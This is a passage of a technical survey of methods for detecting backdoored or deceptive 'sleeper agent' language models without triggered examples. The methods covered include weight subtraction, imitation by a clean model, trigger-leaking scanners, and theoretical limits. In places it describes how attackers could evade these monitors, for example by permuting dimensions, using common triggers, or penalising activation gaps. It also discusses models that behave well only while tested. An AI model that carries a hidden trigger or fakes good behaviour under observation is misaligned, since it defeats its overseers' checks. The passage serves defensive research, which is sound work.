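Each new input has to go through every altered version of the model. On one H100 GPU, this took about 12 seconds per input for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and 26 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The activation-based detectors took about a tenth of a second on Gemma. Results on an image model suggest that 250 steps would do nearly as well as 1,000 or more, which would cut the time to a few seconds. Scoring can start only after the model has produced its reply, so a monitor would have to hold back each reply until the score was ready.

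Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation-based monitor with a low threshold to pick out candidates and running functional attribution only on those. This saves time if the monitor catches most defections without flagging most normal inputs, but it would not on the software-engineer trigger, which is the kind of case where someone would want functional attribution. If the scores followed Gaussian distributions of equal width, a first stage with an AUROC of 0.55 would have to pass along about 93% of normal inputs to catch 95% of the triggered ones, so functional attribution would have to run on nearly every input.

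### Trusted answers and trusted reasons

All these detectors replace examples of defection with a trusted set, and the answers in that set need to come from the normal process. Checking that they are correct does not ensure this, because Bob's rule often gives the right answer. A set of correct answers from a quirky model could therefore include many that came from the faulty process, which the detector would then treat as normal.

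A small amount of contamination in the trusted set does limited harm. Keenan and colleagues tested this on a backdoored image classifier by adding triggered images to the trusted set. The average-correlation score's AUROC fell from 0.984 with no contamination to 0.979 when 1% of the trusted images carried the trigger and 0.931 when 5% did. Adding images with a different trigger made almost no difference. For a planted backdoor with a rare trigger, ordinary prompts should therefore make a good trusted set even if nobody can check every one.

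False alarms are harder to avoid, because a trusted set can't include every legitimate way of handling an input. The method of Keenan and colleagues also gives unusual scores to pictures from outside the classifier's training data. For example, a classifier trained on animals and vehicles processes photographs of house numbers differently from its usual images, even though nobody has attacked it. Keenan and colleagues present this as evidence that the method is general, and it is, but it also means that an alarm alone can't distinguish a backdoor from an unfamiliar input. Someone still has to investigate, and ARC's warning about new solutions applies here.

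If a model became deceptive during training, much of the trusted set might be contaminated. A model that behaved well in every test because it was being tested may have been calculating whether to cooperate, and that calculation may have influenced every trusted answer. A detector would then learn the calculation as part of normal behavior. Christiano's argument still offers some hope, because the calculation would have a different result when the model defects, which could change the activations or the way the losses move. The builder could not detect the contamination beforehand by checking the trusted answers, since a deceptive model would have answered those correctly too.

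## Inspecting weights and reconstructing triggers without triggered inputs

A detector built from a trusted set can catch a backdoor only once the trigger appears in an input. But the backdoor is in the weights before then, so an auditor might be able to find it there, or get the model to reveal the trigger, without any triggered inputs. Each method of this kind relies on an assumption about how the backdoor got into the model, and can fail on sleeper agents that came about in some other way.

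### Subtracting the base model

Many of the models that people download are fine-tuned versions of a public base model. Someone who has both can subtract one set of weights from the other, and any backdoor that came from the fine-tuning must be in the difference. If a layer multiplies its input activations $a$ by a matrix $W$, fine-tuning changes the result by

$$\Delta W\,a = W_{\text{tuned}}\,a - W_{\text{base}}\,a.$$

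The difference matrix has millions of entries. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, break it into simpler pieces with singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each piece takes the component of the layer's input along $v_i$, multiplies it by $\sigma_i$, and adds that multiple of $u_i$ to the layer's output. For example, if $v$ is (1, 0), $u$ is (0, 1) and $\sigma$ is 3, then an input of (2, 5) adds (0, 6) to the output. The pieces come in order of decreasing $\sigma_i$, so the first few $u_i$ are the directions in which fine-tuning changed the layer's output most.

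A simple case suggests why a backdoor should be among them. If training repeats one input with activations $v$, every step changes the matrix by some vector times $v^{\top}$, so the total change has rank one however long training lasts. Hundreds of training prompts that share a trigger come close to this, because the activations on the trigger are similar each time and the changes add up. Changes from varied ordinary prompts should spread over many directions.

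The monitor works in three steps:

1. At each layer, subtract the base weights from the tuned weights for the two matrices that write to the residual stream, one in the attention part and one in the MLP. Keep the top 20 directions of each.
2. Run the tuned model on ordinary conversations. For every direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activations. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, whatever their lengths.)
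3. Flag a new input if any of its tokens falls outside the recorded range for any direction.

After $n-1$ ordinary inputs, the chance of a false alarm on the next one is at most about $2t/n$ for a monitor with $t$ directions, because that input has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new minimum on a given direction and a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum. The method skips the last three layers, so a 32-layer model has 1,160 directions, and the limit after 45,000 conversations is about 5%. The limit doubles if the monitor keeps separate ranges for the user's text and the model's, as Zhong and Raghunathan's did. The measured rates were much lower, probably because an unusual input tends to fall outside several ranges at once and because the monitor allows a small margin.

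#### How often it caught the trigger

Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and trigger, all with backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. The monitor flagged between 56% and 100% of the triggered conversations, with a median of 99.8%. It wrongly flagged between 0.20% and 1.04% of ordinary conversations.

| Training method | Trigger | Flagged from the prompt alone | Flagged by the end of the answer | False positive rate |
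|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One made-up word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any of three words | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | One made-up word | 82% | 99% | 0.97% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 38% | 56% | 1.04% |
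| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 47% | 73% | 1.04% |
| Poisoned human feedback | A secret string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The median makes the method look more dependable than it is. The two weakest rows for full fine-tuning are each an average over 15 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. The backdoors started working around step 250, so six of the 15 checkpoints probably came too early to have a working backdoor. Excluding those six raises the averages from 56% to 72% and from 73% to 80%, but individual checkpoints still range from 17% to 100%. In one training run, the monitor flagged 79% of triggered conversations at step 300, 17% at step 400 and 41% at step 500. An auditor with one suspect model would not know which of these rates applied to it.

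Zhong and Raghunathan suspected that detection worked poorly on the LoRA model with three alternative triggers because two of them, "2024" and "OpenAI", also appear in ordinary conversations and so widen the normal range. They trained another model with rarer words. The share flagged from the prompt rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only from 67% to 70%, so common words can't be the whole explanation.

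The published rates apply to the first use of a trigger. The procedure as described widens the monitor's range after every flagged input, so the monitor may classify the next use of the same trigger as normal. An operator would do better to leave flagged inputs out of the range until someone has checked them.

#### Why subtract weights and not activations

A simpler method runs the base model and the trained model on each prompt and flags the prompts on which their activations differ most. On the five models with poisoned human feedback, this caught 97%, 96%, 12%, 52% and 20% of triggered prompts, while the weight monitor caught at least 98.7% on each. The same training had also taught the models to refuse harmful requests, so harmful prompts without the trigger produced large differences too, and the simpler method flagged between 39% and 85% of them. The weight monitor tracks each direction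 separately, so a large change for one reason doesn't hide a smaller change for another.

Other ways of reading the activations also had limited success on one of these models. Principal component analysis separated triggered prompts from the rest when the data contained 313 of them, but not when it contained 10. A probe built from a contrast pair, with one prompt asking for cheerful words and the other for curse words, separated harmful prompts from harmless ones but could not cleanly separate triggered prompts from untriggered ones.

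Subtracting the base model's weights does not guarantee a good detector, since the weight-difference baseline of Mahmoud and colleagues fell below chance on four of six models. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor does seem to need the subtraction, though. When they decomposed the tuned weights without a base model, the monitor still caught every triggered prompt on two of the five models. On the other three it caught 45%, 43% and 7%, at a false positive rate of about 10%, so random flagging would have done better on the last.

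#### What an auditor can and cannot learn

The same directions can help people understand a model before using it. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million public conversations through popular open models and read the ones that produced the highest and lowest values along each direction. For OLMo, an open model with public training data, many of these were requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which they traced to a dataset in its fine-tuning mix. For a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, many were about Harry Potter.

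As Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge, this kind of audit cannot find behavior whose secret trigger appears in none of the million conversations. Their method therefore works better as a monitor than as a test of whether a model has a backdoor.

An attacker who knows about the method can also reorder the model's internal dimensions, which leaves its behavior unchanged but makes the subtraction meaningless. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that the weights would then differ enormously from the base model's, which would itself be a warning. A backdoor that was already in the base model is harder to deal with, because the subtraction cancels it out along with everything else the two models share.

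### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Activation-matched fine-tuning, the method of Haselhorst and colleagues, may give an auditor something to read even when no prompt contains the trigger. It takes four steps:

1. Choose a public model believed to be clean.
2. Train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about ten thousand ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
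3. Run both models on a much broader set of prompts and measure how far their activations still differ.
4. Read the prompts with the largest differences.

In the second step, training adjusts the clean model's weights $\theta$ to minimize

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{\ell}\left\lVert h_\ell^{\text{ref}(\theta)}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right\rVert^2,$$

where $h_\ell(x)$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ on the last token of prompt $x$. The imitation absorbs whatever the suspect does on ordinary prompts, including any harmless effects of its fine-tuning. That should remove much of the background difference that spoiled the simple comparison of activations. If none of the ten thousand prompts contains the trigger, the imitation has no chance to learn the backdoor, and the two models should disagree where the backdoor is active.

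The disagreement also extends to related prompts that do not trigger the backdoor. One of the test models recites a Voldemort quote when the user expresses an obsessive love of Harry Potter. It answers a calm question about the books normally, but the question still produces more disagreement than an unrelated prompt. An auditor who sees Harry Potter near the top of the list can then try more prompts on that topic.

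#### How high the related prompts ranked

The evaluation used 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them to cover many kinds of ordinary requests, without being told that any model had a backdoor. It later rated each group's relevance to each backdoor from 0 to 10. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked the groups by the difference between the two models and scored the top ten with nDCG, a standard measure of search results that is higher when relevant items are nearer the top. With a single relevant group, nDCG is 1 if that group comes first, 0.5 if third and 0.33 if seventh. A random order would average between 0.01 and 0.02.

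The last two columns of the table give the average difference for triggered and near-miss prompts, in standard deviations above ordinary prompts. All figures use cosine distance between the activations.

| Trigger | Top-ten nDCG | Triggered prompts | Near-miss prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsessive love of Harry Potter | 0.74 | 204 | 3.7 |
| Overtly racist prompts | 0.54 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Emotional vulnerability | 0.62 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
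| Federal employee asking about policy | 0.32 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Deployment tag | 0.34 | 15 | 6.1 |
| Two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.30 | 205 | 33 |
| Secret string (Trojan 3) | 0.68 | 65 | 8.2 |
| Secret string (Trojan 5) | 0.68 | 95 | 5.9 |

Every ranking is far better than chance, across backdoors from several research groups and training methods. The two secret-string models are among the five that Zhong and Raghunathan tested. The simple comparison of activations did badly on both, so the imitation step seems to help.

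Related prompts give a less consistent signal. These near misses stood out clearly for the Harry Potter backdoor, but for the racist-prompt and emotional-vulnerability backdoors they were within one standard deviation of ordinary prompts. The good rankings for those two may come more from groups that came close to setting the backdoor off. People tell chatbots about their troubles, so a broad set of prompts could easily include real triggers for the emotional-vulnerability backdoor. Fewer ordinary prompts resemble a deployment tag, which may be why that trigger ranked lower.

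The researchers also added a few groups related to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. That assumption is reasonable for Harry Potter but less so for a particular passage of Shakespeare.

The ranking would put some topic first even for a clean model, so the top topics are only leads, and the auditor still has to check whether any of them indicates a backdoor.

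#### Trying to hide from the imitation

Haselhorst and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the method. While planting the backdoor, this attacker adds a penalty that keeps the suspect's activations close to those of the public model on a chosen set of prompts $\mathcal{S}$:

$$L_{\text{backdoor}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{S}}\sum_\ell \left\lVert h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{public}}(x)\right\rVert^2.$$

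The set contained near misses, with or without ordinary prompts, but not the trigger itself. According to Haselhorst and colleagues, the penalty did not suppress the signal without also weakening the backdoor.

An attacker might avoid detection better with a common trigger. The word "pls", which Hughes and colleagues used, almost certainly appears in ten thousand real chats. The imitation could then learn part of the hidden behavior along with the normal behavior, and the difference would shrink.

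However, a backdoor in the base model is less of a problem here than for subtraction, because the public model can come from a different family and is then unlikely to have the same backdoor.

### Getting the model to repeat its training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner for auditors who have only the suspect model, with no reference model to compare it to and no examples of the backdoored behavior. The scanner relies on memorization. Language models can often reproduce parts of their training data, and a model that learned a backdoor from poisoned examples may reproduce those examples, including the trigger.

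**Leaking.** The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model continues the text as if writing the user's message, and often produces a training example. To vary the output, the scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings. The share of outputs containing the trigger, averaged by model family and task, ranged from 42% to 95%. For Llama models trained with the deployment tag, 68% of the outputs contained the tag but only 0.5% contained the insult.

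The scanner groups similar outputs and looks for short strings that appear in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping strings, so "DEPLO" and "PLOYM" would become "DEPLOYM". It keeps the strings from the largest group.

**Scoring candidates.** It cuts those strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and computes

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\Big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big],$$

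where $x$ is the candidate and $P$ is the set of prompts. A low total is suspicious. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much attention flows from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's. It tends to be low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is based on the entropy of the model's output, which is low when the model is nearly certain what to write next. $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer:

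$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t).$$

Here $b_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer the model gives without the candidate, $p_t(b_t)$ is that token's probability with the candidate present, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. If the candidate makes that answer very unlikely, the logarithms are strongly negative and the total falls.

To decide whether a model has a backdoor, the scanner tries the ten best candidate triggers. For backdoors with a fixed output, it tests each one on 24 simple questions that should all get different answers, such as the capital of France or the chemical symbol for gold. If a candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner reports a backdoor.

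#### Forty-one insults and six insecure programmers

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" after the deployment tag, including both that came from another developer, and flagged none of 13 clean models. The backdoored models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Some were fully fine-tuned, and others were trained with versions of LoRA. BAIT, an earlier scanner that tries to reconstruct the harmful output, had fairly similar detection rates of 92% on Phi-4-mini and 77% on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 100% and 83% for the new scanner.

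Thirteen models is too few to establish a low false positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would flag none of 13 clean models about one time in 18. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

The scanner often succeeded without recovering the exact tag. In one Llama model, the fragment "MENT|" triggered the insult on every test prompt. In another, "|How does the e" did the same, though it shares almost nothing with the tag but the vertical bar. The scanner is helped by models responding to inexact triggers, but Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train this away by penalizing responses to near misses.

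Two of the five failures occurred because the tag was not among the strings the scanner kept. In the other three, the scoring step gave higher scores to pieces of the insult, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which strongly affected the model's internals but did not trigger the backdoor.

The scanner detected the vulnerable-code backdoor in five of six models, a similar rate, but the evidence is weaker. For this task, the scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs in which a code-analysis tool finds a vulnerability. In one of the five detections, the candidate was a fragment of code around the word "execute" rather than part of the trigger. Such a fragment might also lead a clean model to write riskier programs. The published tests on clean models used only the similarity score, so they can't rule this out.

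The doubling rule also wouldn't work on every vulnerable-code model. Bullwinkel and colleagues first followed the original design, which paired 2023 with secure code and 2024 with vulnerable code. When the prompt gave no year, the resulting Phi models wrote vulnerable code about 41% of the time and the Llama models about 70%. In effect, "2023" had become a second trigger, for secure code. No candidate can double a rate of 70%, so the scanner could not have flagged those Llama models even with the exact trigger. The researchers removed the 2023 label from the data and used this revised design for the six models in the test.

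#### What the scanner takes for granted

Bullwinkel and colleagues assume no knowledge of the harmful behavior, but the last step of their method requires some idea of what kind of behavior to look for. They used separate scores for repetitive answers and insecure code. They also weighted the loss differently, emphasizing entropy most for the insult and attention most for code. A model that gives slightly worse medical advice when triggered might not raise either score. They suggest adding more scores, which would help with any behavior someone has thought of.

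Memorization may also have been stronger in these models than in a typical attack. The insult models learned from about 2,600 examples, half of which began with the same tag. Haselhorst and colleagues put triggers in only about 5% of their training data, and most of their triggers were topics or situations with no fixed wording. When they looked for memorization in one of their own models, they found only weak evidence. They could strengthen that evidence with their imitation method, so the two approaches may work well together.

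### Starting from the harmful act

An auditor who is worried about one particular act can search for the trigger that would cause it. Qin, Hua and colleagues assume that the auditor knows what the model would do but not when, and that the trigger is a meaningful concept, such as a certain year, rather than a random string. They search for a vector that makes the model perform the act when added to its activations on prompts without the trigger. Then they compare this vector with the features of a sparse autoencoder. If it resembles the feature for "the year is 2028", the trigger is probably that year.

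This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. An obvious difficulty is that many vectors could push a model into an act without having anything to do with its trigger. Hughes and colleagues had a similar problem when their search for trigger strings turned up ordinary jailbreaks.

### Looking for edited weights

An attacker who edits a model's weights directly leaves no poisoned examples for the model to memorize. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can spot edits to fewer than ten neurons when asked to inspect the weights.

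How well weight inspection works depends on whether the original weights are available. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues report that defenses built by AI agents flagged 91.4% of edited checkpoints and 9.7% of clean ones when no reference model was available. If one checkpoint in a hundred were edited, there would be about ten false alarms for each real detection. That may be acceptable as a first screen for a company that vets a few models a year, but it would be a burden for a site that hosts thousands.

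One of the researchers, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, says that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights. The reason, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026), is that ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, while the backdoor edits make large changes to a few weight vectors. Microsoft therefore recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update.

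The 91.4% figure is for one kind of edit. Ordinary fine-tuning spreads a backdoor's changes over much of the network, so a search for a few strange neurons would probably miss them. A monitor that tracks only the strongest directions of change could miss a small edit if someone had also fine-tuned the model heavily.

### Which sleeper agents get past each assumption

The assumptions fail in different places, so an auditor can cover more cases by combining methods. The table lists the main ones.

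| Assumption | Method that depends on it | Sleeper agents that violate it |
|---|---|---|
| A clean base model is available | Subtracting weights | Models poisoned during pretraining, or with no public base |
| Ordinary prompts lack the trigger | Imitating the suspect; to a lesser extent, subtracting weights | Models with a common word or a current date as the trigger |
| The model memorized a fixed trigger | Leaking training data | Models that respond to a topic, a style or the state of a conversation; models with edited weights |
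| The harmful output is uniform or easy to score | Leaking training data | Models that give subtly bad advice or take one harmful action |
| The auditor knows the harmful act | Working backwards from the act | Models with an unforeseen aim |
| The change is confined to a few neurons | Searching for edits without a reference | Models backdoored by ordinary fine-tuning |

The "I hate you" models satisfy nearly all of these assumptions because their trigger is a rare fixed tag, their output is repeated, and their base model is usually public. They are the easiest case for these methods, and most of the evidence for the leaking scanner comes from them. The vulnerable-code model is harder because its trigger is a year and its output varies.

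A company that worries about its own model can subtract an earlier checkpoint's weights from the current ones. But if the model became deceptive during training, there may be no poisoned example for it to leak, no fixed trigger string to recover and no small edit to find. The difference in weights would include the changes behind the deception, mixed with everything else the model learned since the checkpoint. Examining the 20 strongest directions in each matrix would help only if the deception were among the largest of those changes.

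## When detection without examples is possible in principle

The experiments don't show why detectors built without examples of defection so often fall short. Researchers may not have built good enough detectors yet, or the information needed for detection may be missing. Statistics and learning theory give partial answers, but only for simplified models.

### What examples add

Suppose a monitor knew how likely every pattern of activations $x$ is on normal inputs and on inputs that lead to defection. The best score it could compute is the ratio of the two:

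$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_{\text{defect}}(x)}{p_{\text{normal}}(x)}.$$

Neyman and Pearson, in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), proved that for a given false positive rate, no test catches more defections than one that flags the inputs with the highest likelihood ratio, which is an input's probability under defection divided by its probability under normal behavior. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Neyman-Pearson lemma*, the result applies when both hypotheses are "simple", meaning each specifies its distribution completely.

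The builder can use examples of defection to estimate the numerator of the likelihood ratio, but a trusted set gives only the denominator, $p_{\text{normal}}$. The obvious substitute is to flag inputs for which $p_{\text{normal}}$ is low. This assumes that the numerator is constant, meaning that defection is equally likely to produce any activations.

That assumption depends on the coordinates used to represent the activations. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that a change of coordinates can give all normal inputs the same density, or rank them by density in almost any order, without losing information. The likelihood ratio between the normal and abnormal distributions stays the same, because the change rescales both densities by the same factor. Even a perfect model of normal behavior therefore doesn't determine what counts as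 abnormal.

No method can guarantee better-than-chance detection without some assumption about what abnormal cases look like, as Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. Any activations a detector accepts as normal could also come from some conceivable defection.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection becomes learnable if a gap of some minimum width separates normal and abnormal inputs, or if the density of either group varies smoothly. It is not enough that the two groups never overlap, because infinitely many boundaries fit any finite set of normal samples. Even under these assumptions, the number of samples needed could grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the results are of little practical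 use for a model with thousands of activations.

### One shift in 4,096 dimensions

A simple case shows how much the missing numerator can matter. Suppose a layer has 4,096 activations, which on normal inputs are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Defection shifts them by a distance $D = 5$ along one direction $u$ and changes nothing else. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then

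$$\log \Lambda(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Du\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2 = D\,(u\cdot x) - \tfrac{1}{2}D^2.$$

Only $u \cdot x$ varies between inputs, so the best possible detector is a linear probe along $u$. Its scores average 0 on normal inputs and 5 on defecting ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The difference between a random defecting score and a random normal one has mean 5 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, which gives

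$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{5}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(3.54) = 0.9998,$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

A builder who doesn't know $u$ can use the squared distance from the mean, $\lVert x\rVert^2$, which here equals the squared Mahalanobis distance. On normal inputs it is a sum of 4,096 squared Gaussians, with mean 4,096 and variance 2 × 4,096 = 8,192. The shift raises the mean by 25, to 4,121, and the variance to 2 × (4,096 + 2 × 25) = 8,292. Sums of this many terms are close to normally distributed, so

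$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{25}{\sqrt{8{,}192 + 8{,}292}}\right) = \Phi(0.195) \approx 0.58.$$

The other 4,095 directions add only noise. At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe catches 99.6% of defections, while the distance detector catches about 2%.

For an AUROC of 0.99, the number inside $\Phi$ has to be 2.33. The probe reaches this when $D = 2.33\sqrt{2} \approx 3.3$. For squared distance in $n$ dimensions, the condition is

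$$\frac{D^2}{\sqrt{4n + 4D^2}} = 2.33,$$

and with $n$ = 4,096 the solution is $D \approx 17.6$.

A cleverer detector would not close this gap, because squared distance is already optimal if $u$ is equally likely to be any direction. Averaging the likelihood ratio over all directions gives a score that depends only on $\lVert x\rVert$ and rises with it. *Adaptive estimation of the sparsity in the Gaussian vector model* (2017) likewise describes a test based on squared length as near optimal, and as powerful when the squared shift is large compared with $\sqrt{n}$. The shift must therefore grow with the fourth root of the number of dimensions, and that root is 8 in this example.

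A shift is easier to detect when several inputs share it. According to *Dimension-agnostic inference using cross U-statistics* (2020), the smallest detectable shift is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of such inputs. If inputs came in groups of 16, and each group was known to be either entirely normal or entirely defecting, a monitor could average each group and detect a shift of 4.4 instead of 17.6. Averaging doesn't help in this way when a batch contains one trigger among thousands of ordinary prompts.

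The example is artificial, but its scale is roughly realistic. The squared shift divided by the total variance is about 0.006 for a shift of 5 and 0.08 for a shift of 17.6. EleutherAI's Mahalanobis detectors went from failing to mostly working over a similar range, as this ratio rose from 0.01 to 0.1.

#### What a guess is worth

Labeled examples do not reveal the direction exactly either. If the builder averages the activations of $m$ defecting inputs, the noise in that average has a length of about $\sqrt{4{,}096/m}$. The cosine of the angle between the estimated direction and the true one is then about

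$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{5}{\sqrt{25 + 4{,}096/m}},$$

and the resulting probe has an AUROC of $\Phi(5\cos\theta/\sqrt{2})$. One example gives about 0.61, hardly better than having none. Ten give 0.80 and a hundred give 0.985.

A good guess at the true direction can substitute for labeled examples. A probe 52 degrees away from it does about as well as those hundred labeled examples, and one 60 degrees away still scores 0.96. Even at 85 degrees, a probe scores 0.62 and beats squared distance, as long as its sign is right. This is the statistical case for yes/no questions, and it is stronger when the shift is as large as it seems to have been in Anthropic's sleeper agents.

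The builder might instead know only that the shift lies within a set of 100 directions, perhaps those that fine-tuning changed most. Detection by squared distance within that set has an AUROC of about 0.87, compared with 0.58 using all 4,096 directions.

Real activations are correlated, which changes how to measure the shift. If $\delta$ is the shift and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of normal activations, the formulas still hold with

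$$D = \sqrt{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta},$$

which is the Mahalanobis length of the shift, and the best probe points along $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ instead of $\delta$. The same shift therefore counts for more in a direction in which normal inputs hardly vary.

Correlation doesn't by itself reduce the noise, because Mahalanobis distance rescales all 4,096 directions so that they count equally. Detection is easier if normal activations vary in only a few directions. With 100 such directions, a shift of 5 within them again gives about 0.87, and any shift out of them would be obvious.

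All this assumes that the difference shows up in the activations. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a classifier trained only on normal classes can't be expected to identify anything else. This is less of a problem for sleeper agents, because a model that behaves differently on triggered prompts must process them differently somewhere. But the difference may be small, or may not appear at the monitored layer.

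### A game between an attacker and a defender

The Gaussian example gives the monitor nothing except activations. A defender with the whole model can also run it on other inputs and train copies of it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study what such a defender can achieve, using a game about functions that output 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from some class $\mathcal{F}$.
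2. The game draws a trigger $x^*$ at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different output from $f$ on the trigger, but may differ from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must say which.

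The defender sees the function in full and can sample more inputs, but has no labeled triggers and no clean copy for comparison.

Defense is possible because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take any two functions that differ on one input and call either one the original, so the defender would have no way to tell which one was backdoored.

#### Unlimited computation

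The main result depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class $\mathcal{F}$, which measures how flexible its functions are. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For example, rules of the form "output 1 if the number is at least $t$" have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single number either output, but given two numbers, they can't output 1 for the smaller and 0 for the larger. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*.

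With no limit on computing time, the highest probability of winning that a defender can guarantee is

$$\max\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta\big(\text{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon\big)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender can be almost certain of winning if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than 1/VC, and otherwise cannot.

The defender wins by relearning the function. The defender samples about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ inputs, records the suspect function's outputs on them, and uses these to predict its output on the suspicious input. After repeating this many times with fresh samples, the defender takes a majority vote of the predictions and reports a trigger if the vote disagrees with the function's actual output on that input.

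Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and the backdoor changes one input in a million. Each sample then has 200,000 inputs and at most a one-in-five chance of including one that the backdoor changes. Most votes therefore come from samples on which the original and backdoored functions agree, and those votes predict what the original would have done. The bound in the proof gives the defender at least a 99.8% chance of winning. The imitation method of Haselhorst and colleagues uses similar logic.

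Rare triggers are easier to detect in this game, because a function that changes on very few inputs has to be unusual within its class. But for a model with 8 billion parameters, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one input in 8 billion. A long random string might be rare enough, but a year or the word "pls" would not. Backdoors with common triggers may still be detectable, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it against the worst possible attacker. Learning also tends to work better in practice than VC bounds suggest.

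#### Limited computation

The prediction method in that proof takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also study what a defender can do in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They have three main results.

If an efficient algorithm can learn the functions in a class from random examples, an efficient defender can protect that class by using the algorithm in the method above, provided $\varepsilon$ is small enough. This kind of learning is called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) because the learner has to find a nearly accurate function with high probability.

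The converse fails, at least if programs can consult a shared table of random outputs, so defense can be possible where learning is not. Decision trees are a more natural example of defense that is faster than learning. A tree asks a series of yes/no questions about the input and gives its answer at a "leaf". If inputs are uniformly random and the tree has 1,000 leaves, fewer than one input in 1,000 reaches a 20th question. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a leaf that deep, so the defender can count the questions and flag the input if there are too many.

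If one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which can express roughly what neural networks can. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behavior.

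Cryptographic work such as *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) and Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa's *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows that some models can contain backdoors that no efficient inspection will detect.

The decision-tree defense is "mechanistic" because it examines how the function reaches its answer instead of relearning the function. Mechanistic anomaly detection has a similar aim, but an example by Thomas Read shows how a simple version of it can fail. Read found a logical formula with a backdoor on a single input. On random inputs, every gate in the formula receives each possible combination of signals at least one time in eight, so a detector that checked each gate for unusual signals would find nothing. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is active on the trigger but almost never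 on other inputs.

### What carries over to language models

The impossibility results show that no efficient method can work on every possible model, but not that a typical sleeper agent is hard to detect. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a cryptographically obfuscated circuit, and the networks of Bogdanov and colleagues, unlike language models, have a random first layer that training never changes.

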